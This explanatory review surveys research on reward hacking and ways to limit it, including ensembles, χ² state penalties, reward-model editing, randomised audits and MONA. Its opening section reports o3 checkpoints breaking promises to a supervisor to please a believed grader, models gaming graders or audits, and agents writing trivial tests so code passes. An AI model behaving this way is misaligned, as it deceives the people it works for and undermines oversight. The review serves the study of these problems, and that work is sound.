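Researchers fine-tuned two copies of a model on matching sets of invented documents. One set implied that the grader rewards completing tasks while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other implied the reverse. They then gave both copies a coding task that the model could finish only by breaking a promise it had made to its supervisor. A model that ignores the grader should either behave roughly the same under both sets of beliefs or do what it believes the leadership prefers.

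The researchers used documents because stating the grader's preference in the prompt can look like a test. In one case where the prompt did state it, GPT-5.5 treated the conflict between grader and user as a test and submitted the code the user would want.

They tested checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run that concentrated on capabilities and included no safety training.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
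|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint might have absorbed the documents better. A separate set of 14 coding evaluations provides some check on this, using documents that described preferences about style, such as single or double quotation marks. As training went on, the model increasingly followed the grader's preferences over those of users or developers. When the conflict was between two other authorities, such as users and developers, its behaviour changed comparatively little. Better absorption alone should have strengthened the documents' effect in both cases. However, the shift towards the grader varied between evaluations, and all the checkpoints came from one training run.

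Training a model to exploit its graders had a larger effect. In OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, opposing beliefs about what the grader preferred shifted behaviour towards the supposed preference by an average of 33 percentage points. In a version that had received such training, the shift was 86 points. Højmark and colleagues had not trained that version themselves, so it also let them test whether their method could detect a known tendency.

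These results weaken the claim that reinforcement learning rarely makes reward a target, at least for large language models, which already know what graders are. They fit the route Turner described. For instance, early training snapshots of Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a grader would check and adjusted their answers to suit. Updates can strengthen that kind of reasoning whenever it succeeds. But a model that follows the grader's preferences need not value reward for its own sake. It might follow them to avoid being modified and so protect some other goal. Højmark and colleagues' measure doesn't distinguish these motives, which would lead to different behaviour once the model believed that no grader could affect it.

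Training with a faulty grader also doesn't automatically produce reward-seeking. In EleutherAI's coding experiments, models learned exploits very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for exploits. In one run, the gap used to measure exploits grew about five times more slowly than the reward.

In the test, o3 acted on what it had learned about the grader from the documents, and the grader's real scores played no part. This matters for the planning argument because a reward-seeking agent can plan to exploit a flaw only if it knows or suspects that the flaw exists. It could learn of one from published research on reward-model biases, from its own training or by inspecting the grader's code. If nobody has noticed an error and the agent can't predict it, the agent would still have to find it by chance, as a policy that doesn't plan would.

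## Methods that limit or correct over-optimisation

A developer who knows a reward model has errors can optimise against it less, look for signs that its scores are unreliable, or correct the errors already found. For an agent, the developer can also change the training so that long plans to exploit the score earn nothing extra. Inoculation prompting leaves the flawed reward in place, so it does none of these. Most of the experiments below used models that write single pieces of text, so there is much less evidence about agents.

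### Stopping early and not taking the top score

The simplest method is early stopping. Developers save the policy at intervals, measure the quality of each saved version with something other than the reward model, and keep the best one. Early stopping would have avoided the decline in benchmark quality in the counselling experiment by Baldo and colleagues.

Early stopping works only as well as the measure that decides when to stop. OpenAI's user trial didn't reveal GPT-4o's sycophancy, and the measured success of the robot that learned to open the wrong drawer was still rising, so neither measure gave developers a reason to stop. Karwowski and colleagues' stopping rule needs only a limit on how much the proxy reward differs from the true reward, but it often stops training too soon. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty did no better than stopping early at the same KL distance from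 the initial policy.

A quantiliser also limits optimisation pressure, by picking at random from the reference policy's top-scoring options, such as the top 10% by proxy reward, instead of always taking the highest-scoring one. *Correlated Proxies* lists it among the alternatives to a penalty. With a 10% cutoff, no option becomes more than ten times as likely as it was under the reference policy. In the earlier example of 1,000 actions, a maximiser always picks the overrated action, while this quantiliser picks it only 1% of the time and would pick a uniquely good action just as rarely.

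### Penalising changes in the states an agent reaches

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan) defines reward hacking as optimising a proxy in a way that leaves true reward below a base policy's. The definition covers only proxies that have a positive correlation, r, with the true reward across the situations and actions that the base policy produces, because designers usually imagine some ordinary range of behaviour and pick a reward that tracks their goal within it.

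One of their test cases is a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars help to regulate the flow. The true reward rises as total travel time across all cars falls, and the proxy is average speed. The two are correlated when people drive normally. The optimised cars learned to block the on-ramps, so motorway traffic moved freely while other cars waited on the ramps indefinitely. Human drivers hardly ever block ramps, so the correlation under normal driving did not show whether the proxy would still track the true reward when cars did so.

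Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower limit on the change in true reward:

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) χ²))

Gains in proxy and true reward are both measured in standard deviations under the base policy. The χ² (chi-squared) divergence measures how far the new policy has moved from the base policy. It is the ratio of each situation-action pair's probability under the new policy to its probability under the base policy, averaged over the new policy's behaviour, minus 1. If proxy and true reward have a correlation of 0.8, a policy that raises the proxy by 1 at a χ² of 1 must raise true reward by at least 0.5. If the same proxy gain requires a χ² of 4, true reward could fall by up to 0.25.

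The proxy gain can't exceed √χ², so a policy is certain to beat the base policy only if its proxy gain is more than √(1 − r²) times the largest gain possible at that χ² distance. That threshold is 60% of the largest gain when the correlation r is 0.8 and 95% when it is 0.3, so a weak proxy supports very little optimisation. The theorem leads to a training objective of the proxy reward minus λ√χ², where λ is the proxy's standard deviation times √(1 − r²).

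This penalty differs from the usual KL penalty in RLHF, which compares the probabilities of actions. Comparing actions is enough for a chatbot that gives a single answer, but an agent's small changes in action can accumulate. In a simulation of diabetes care, the proxy put too much weight on the cost of insulin. The optimised policy tended to give only slightly less insulin than the base policy in any given situation, but the patient's glucose ended up far outside the healthy range. A penalty on changes in dose would be very small in this case, while a penalty on changes in glucose levels would be much larger. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no penalty on action probabilities can give a general guarantee like theirs.

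The χ² divergence is also much more sensitive to rare events than the KL divergence. In the earlier example, a disastrous answer became a million times as likely at a KL divergence of only 0.013 nats, but the χ² divergence for the same change is about 1,000. With a correlation of 0.8, the penalty would be about 19 standard deviations of proxy reward. The theorem holds only if the proxy's variance is finite, so it doesn't cover the most extreme of the heavy-tailed errors for which a KL penalty fails.

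Nobody can calculate an agent's distribution of states exactly, so Laidlaw and colleagues estimated it by training a second network to distinguish the new policy's states and actions from the base policy's. The table gives the true reward in their experiments (higher is better), with the traffic and glucose figures in thousands.

| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on states and actions | Trained on true reward |
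|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Watering tomatoes (grid world) | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Chat | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not tested |

Without a penalty, every policy ended up performing much worse than the base policy. The state-based penalty recovered 86% of the possible improvement on the glucose task but only 11% on the pandemic task. In chat, where penalising states and penalising actions are equivalent, the χ² penalty's advantage over the KL penalty was smaller than the variation between training runs with the KL penalty.

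These are among the few results for agents, but the proxies outside chat were hand-written formulas, not learned reward models. Each figure comes from the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward, and a developer couldn't observe the true reward. The strength given by the theory depends on r, which is also unknown, although the state-based penalties worked over a fairly wide range of strengths. Such a penalty also keeps the agent near the base policy, so it is better suited to improving familiar work than to finding new methods.

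### Ensembles and pessimism

A reward model returns a single number even for a response unlike any in its training data. A pessimistic method lowers the score when the estimate is uncertain. If one answer scores 8, give or take 4, and another scores 6, give or take 1, subtracting the uncertainty leaves 4 and 5, so the method picks the second answer.

Developers can estimate the uncertainty by training several reward models, called an ensemble, and measuring how much they disagree. They then need a rule for combining the scores. Suppose three reward models score answer A at 9, 3 and 2, and answer B at 5, 5 and 4.

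| Rule | Answer A (9, 3, 2) | Answer B (5, 5, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 4.67 | 4.67 |
| Median | 3 | 5 |
| Minimum | 2 | 4 |
| Mean minus half the variance | −0.11 | 4.56 |

A and B have the same mean score. If the highest score for A were 10 instead of 9, A would have the higher mean, although two of the three reward models score it well below B. All the other rules rank B higher. The difference between the rules grows during training, because a policy that exploits one reward model's error can keep raising the mean, while the minimum is still the lowest score any of the models gives.

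Taking the minimum or median of an ensemble's scores makes sense only if the members score on the same scale. Comparisons fix only the differences between a member's scores for answers to the same prompt, so one member could score all those answers 100 points lower than the others do. The minimum would then always be that member's score. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) prevents this with a small training penalty that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

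Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeated the gold-reward experiment of Gao and colleagues with ensembles of five reward models. The five had the same starting model and training data, and differed only in the random initial values of the scoring layer and the order of the data. In one version, the researchers reversed 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between people.

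For best-of-n with up to 12,500 samples, neither the minimum nor the variance penalty led to over-optimisation, but the mean did when the labels were noisy. The ensembles' final gold reward was up to about 30% higher than the average for single reward models with clean labels, and up to about 75% higher with noisy ones. In reinforcement learning, the minimum and the variance penalty reduced over-optimisation but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty of 0.01 eliminated it without noticeably reducing performance. With a single reward model, the KL penalty had to be 20 times larger, which made the final policy significantly worse.

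Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion with real human preferences. They pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seeds, then made five reward models from each. All 25 reward models were about equally accurate on ordinary test pairs. But two reward models from different pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time on which of 16 answers was best. Reward models from the same pretraining run overrated each other's choices, which means they shared errors.

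An ensemble of reward models from different pretraining runs worked better than one from a single run. With the largest reward models, the best-of-n summaries it selected beat the starting policy's 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for the single-run ensemble and 85.3% for a single reward model. In reinforcement learning, quality still declined in some runs, though least often with the more varied ensemble. These quality scores came from a larger reward model trained on the same preferences. Scores from a separate language model that was not trained on those preferences showed more decline, so the main figures may be too favourable.

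Some exploits scored well with every reward model in an ensemble. About 8% of the assistant responses in the preference data were lists, but about half of the policy's responses were lists after training against an ensemble. Summaries doubled in length and copied twice as much of the original text, but when the reward measured factual accuracy, they became shorter and left out numbers.

If five reward models each overrate a certain bad answer 10% of the time, and their errors are independent, all five overrate it once in 100,000 times. If the error comes from their common training data, all five may overrate it together 10% of the time, and using the lowest of their scores is no safer than using a single score. Their agreement then looks like certainty. The models have all learned that slightly longer summaries are better, so they also agree that much longer ones are better still, even though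 none saw such summaries in training.

The two studies may differ because Coste and colleagues added random label errors, which don't consistently favour any feature, while real raters' errors may repeatedly favour the same ones. Their findings also differ on how to combine the reward models' scores. Eisenstein and colleagues found that the mean usually performed best or close to it and the minimum generally did worse, so the benefits of pessimistic scoring don't always outweigh its drawbacks. Both studies tested only text.

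### Relabelling the policy's new outputs

People can notice an error that every member of an ensemble shares, and new comparisons of the policy's own outputs make such an error easier to correct. For example, when 8% of responses are lists, only about 15% of random pairs compare a list with ordinary prose. When half of the policy's responses are lists, half of the pairs make that comparison, so each batch of new labels contains more than three times as much direct evidence about whether people want lists.

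A 2025 study by Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, cited in *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026), found that repeated rounds of RLHF reduced over-optimisation, but by less each time. One round can achieve very little, as when Baldo and colleagues' counselling policy mostly replaced its old bad behaviours with new ones.

Larger datasets help even without relabelling. In best-of-64 experiments by Wang and colleagues, the share of the proxy gain with no matching gain in gold reward fell from 42% with 5,000 training pairs to 25% with 20,000 and 17% with 80,000. However, the labels came from the gold reward, so the experiments leave out mistakes that human raters would repeat in every round. For agents, each new label is also more expensive, because someone has to read two long trajectories instead of two replies.

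### Editing a bias out of the reward model

Developers can try to remove a known bias from a reward model without collecting new preferences. In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) target Markdown, the markup that produces headings, bold text and lists. They had a language model write 500 answers with Markdown, then strip out the markup without changing the words. Any difference between the reward model's internal responses to the two versions must come from the formatting.

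To find the cause, they used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that translates a model's internal activity into a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. They selected the ten features that responded most strongly and consistently to Markdown, set them to zero, and translated the result back into internal activity before the reward model computed its score.

This raised the accuracy of six Llama-based reward models on the hard questions in *RM-Bench* by an average of 7.3 points without lowering overall performance. Most of the formatting features were in the first few layers of the network. The autoencoders, which came from the original Llama model, reproduced the reward models' activity poorly beyond the first ten layers, so the method might miss a bias that forms deeper in the network.

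*HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) addresses faults that are harder to remove from a text. Two attorneys helped write sound answers to questions about law, policy and compliance. A language model then rewrote each answer to include one serious flaw, such as a fake authority or a missing caveat, while keeping its length and structure. When the flaw was missing caveats, one reward model with 3 billion parameters preferred the sound answer only 21% of the time.

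For each fault they wanted to correct, Liu and colleagues took the training pairs that fooled the reward model and averaged the difference between the embeddings of the flawed and sound answers, which gave a direction for that fault. They then subtracted the part of the scoring layer's weights that lay along any of these directions. This has the same effect on the score as removing the directions from every embedding, which is what Fein and colleagues did.

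After editing, the eight reward models chose the sound answer 15 to 36 percentage points more often on the targeted faults. Editing improved every model more than fine-tuning on the same examples did. On faults the edit did not target, three of the eight got worse by up to 1.9 points, and one lost about 7 points on hard mathematics questions.

In all eight cases, the best setting subtracted more than the whole component, from 1.1 to 2.5 times as much. Subtracting 1.25 times the component turns the reward for a fault's direction into a penalty a quarter as large. That may be harmless when the direction represents fake authorities, but it could penalise good answers that have similar features. The gains reported for both methods were measured on fixed pairs of texts, not on policies trained with the edited scores.

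### When the pressure moves to another bias

A length penalty can shorten answers as intended and still make a policy less accurate. Lamparth and colleagues tested penalties of up to 8 points per 100 tokens. At the highest penalty, the average answer shrank from 204 tokens to 170, and accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. But accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41%, while the policy's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. A developer who checked only answer length and multiple-choice accuracy would have missed both changes.

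The likely reason is that expressing doubt takes words. At that penalty, an answer with a 12-token hedge loses almost a full point, and reward models already tend to score confident answers higher. The policy can therefore shorten its answers by dropping caveats. Sycophancy did not change significantly, so the penalty did not affect every other bias equally.

Lamparth and colleagues also retested a published correction that adjusts scores for length. Across all responses to a set of prompts, it cut the average correlation between length and score from 0.32 to 0.04. But among responses to the same prompt, all four recent reward models then tended to give shorter answers higher scores, and for three of them this correlation was stronger than the original one. Best-of-n and GRPO compare responses to the same prompt, so the correlation within each prompt is the one that affects the policy. On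 school mathematics problems, the correction lowered the accuracy of one reward model's selected answers by 3.6 points.

Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published corrections for reward model biases and found that none came with enough evidence to show that a bias had been removed and not just replaced by another. Twelve of the studies found that true quality improved after optimisation, but didn't report whether other biases had grown. Lamparth and colleagues recommend optimising at least two different reference policies against the corrected reward, then measuring length, confidence and sycophancy together. This would catch a shift from one of these biases to another, but not a shift to a bias that nobody thought to measure.

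### Rewards built from named criteria

Developers can look for unwanted incentives before training if the reward is a weighted sum of criteria that people can read. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) built such a reward from Anthropic's constitution, which describes how Claude should behave. They turned the constitution into 329 criteria, such as whether a response overstates its certainty, and used the 89 most relevant to their experiments. A language model scored each response on each criterion and also ranked the responses. The researchers then fitted the weights that best reproduced those rankings.

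Suppose the fitted weights are 1 for accuracy and 0.4 for sycophancy. An honest response with an accuracy of 0.8 and no sycophancy scores 0.8, while a flattering one with an accuracy of 0.5 and a sycophancy of 1 scores 0.9. Anyone who reads the weights can see that sycophancy is rewarded, and changing its weight to −0.4 reduces the flattering response's score to 0.1. In a conventional reward model, the same preference would be spread over millions of parameters.

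Gaebler and colleagues found that their fitted reward encouraged sycophancy. Because a response might agree with the user without being sycophantic, their judge compared each response with new ones to the same question with the user's opinion removed. Penalising sycophancy made the trained models much less sensitive to users' opinions, including on topics left out of training. In another experiment, conventional reward models largely reproduced a gender bias in the preference labels, while the rubric reproduced much less of it.

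Changing one weight can still affect other behaviour. A higher weight on fulfilling requests made models more helpful but also more willing to give harmful answers. The training also put little optimisation pressure on the scores, because the researchers taught the model to imitate the highest-scoring candidate for each prompt and did not use repeated reinforcement learning. Gaebler and colleagues cite evidence that policies can exploit rubrics with hand-set weights. Readable weights show what the developer meant to reward, but the judge can still misread a response. All of these tests involved text.

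### How often to audit

When checking every response during training is impractical, developers can check some of them. Wang and colleagues borrow this idea from tax enforcement. In their experiment, most responses received the proxy reward, but each had some chance of being audited. An audited response received the gold reward instead, minus a fine if the proxy reward exceeded the gold reward by more than a set tolerance.

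The researchers kept the expected fine constant by pairing rare audits with large fines and frequent audits with small ones. Judge models from an unrelated family then compared the trained policy's responses with those of the starting policy.

| Training condition | Responses audited | Fine per excess point | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No audit | 0% | none | 66.6% |
| Rare, severe audits | 2% | 50 | 67.2% |
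| Audits without fines | 5% | 0 | 68.0% |
| Frequent, mild audits | 20% | 5 | 71.4% |
| Targeted audits | 8.2% | 20 | 73.1% |
| Length penalty | 0% | none | 60.4% |
| Minimum of two reward models | 0% | none | 61.4% |

Frequent, mild audits worked better than rare, severe ones. If the proxy overrates a response by 1.5 points more than the tolerance, the fine is 75 points under the rare audits and 7.5 under the frequent ones. Under the rare audits, a few large fines therefore dominate the training updates, while most overrated responses go unpunished. Unlike GRPO, the training algorithm did not divide scores by their spread, so the size of this effect may depend on the algorithm.

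Targeted audits checked a response when the reward model scored it much higher than a second reward model from another family did. The policy's outputs increasingly triggered this rule, so the audits covered 8.2% of responses instead of the planned 5%. For the same number of audits, targeting was no more effective than choosing at random. Slightly more responses than expected fell just below the audit threshold. The policy may have been learning to avoid audits, but this could also have been chance. An agent that understood the rule could presumably avoid targeted audits more effectively, but it couldn't predict random ones.

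The length penalty and the two-member ensemble both did worse than no correction. The two reward models overrated different behaviours, and each policy learned the ones its own reward model overrated. Policies trained against one model invented details about nonexistent people or things in at least 97% of tests. Policies trained against the other left at least two-thirds of ordinary factual questions unanswered, typically explaining how to look up the answer instead. A general remedy such as a length penalty corrects neither fault.

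The policies had only 1 to 2 billion parameters and wrote single responses. A pair of larger reward models did the auditing, which made it cheap. Training used about 307,000 responses, so auditing 20% of them required about 61,000 checks. Few developers could pay people to check that many responses carefully, and checking long agent trajectories would cost far more.

### Rewarding each step by its foreseen usefulness

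All these methods try to make the score more reliable or to limit how far a policy moves in pursuit of it. *MONA* (2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", instead changes which rewards an agent's action can earn. In ordinary reinforcement learning, training reinforces an action for everything that follows it, so an agent can learn to prepare an exploit at step 3 that pays off at step 20. Under MONA, training reinforces each step only for

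immediate reward + approval

where approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the step improves the agent's future prospects. The overseer can be a person or a model, and the estimate must not depend on what happens later.

A coding agent might write tests and then a program, earning 1 point if the program passes. The program passes 60% of the time with thorough tests and 95% of the time with trivial ones, so ordinary training reinforces trivial tests. Under MONA, an overseer reads the tests before the program exists and gives thorough ones 0.8 and trivial ones 0.3. Whether the program later passes no longer affects the reward for writing the tests, so the agent learns to write thorough ones. The overseer only needs to recognise that trivial tests are less useful, not that they are a way to cheat.

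For the same reason, the agent gains nothing from a long strategy that the overseer can't understand. The preparatory steps get no extra approval, and the eventual reward doesn't reinforce them. This addresses the worry about planning agents more directly than a better reward model does, because the agent no longer benefits from finding a distant state that the reward model overrates.

The agent can still exploit an error within a single step, for example by writing tests that look thorough but check very little. *MONA* presents this as a deliberate trade-off, because single-step exploits are, it argues, easier to deal with than multi-step ones. The trade-off is less attractive if one step can do a lot, such as running a long script that deletes files.

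The method also limits what the agent can learn. In ordinary training, an agent can learn an odd-looking move because it leads to success. Under MONA, a chess program would not learn a sacrifice that its overseer considered unsound, even if the sacrifice won every game. In the coding example, the agent passes 60% of the time instead of 95%, although a pass is now better evidence that the code is correct. The overseer also has to judge every step, so a 50-step task needs 50 assessments where ordinary training might use one. If a reward model makes these assessments, it may make the same kinds of error as any other reward model.

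Judging steps in advance conflicts with the remedy Liang and colleagues found for their shopping assistant, which was to delay the rating until after a simulated purchase. Delaying the rating helps when the agent can't tamper with the outcome and the rater can see it clearly, as with a television's resolution. Judging steps in advance is safer when the agent can manipulate the result, as a coding agent can when it writes its own tests, provided the overseer can recognise a useful step.
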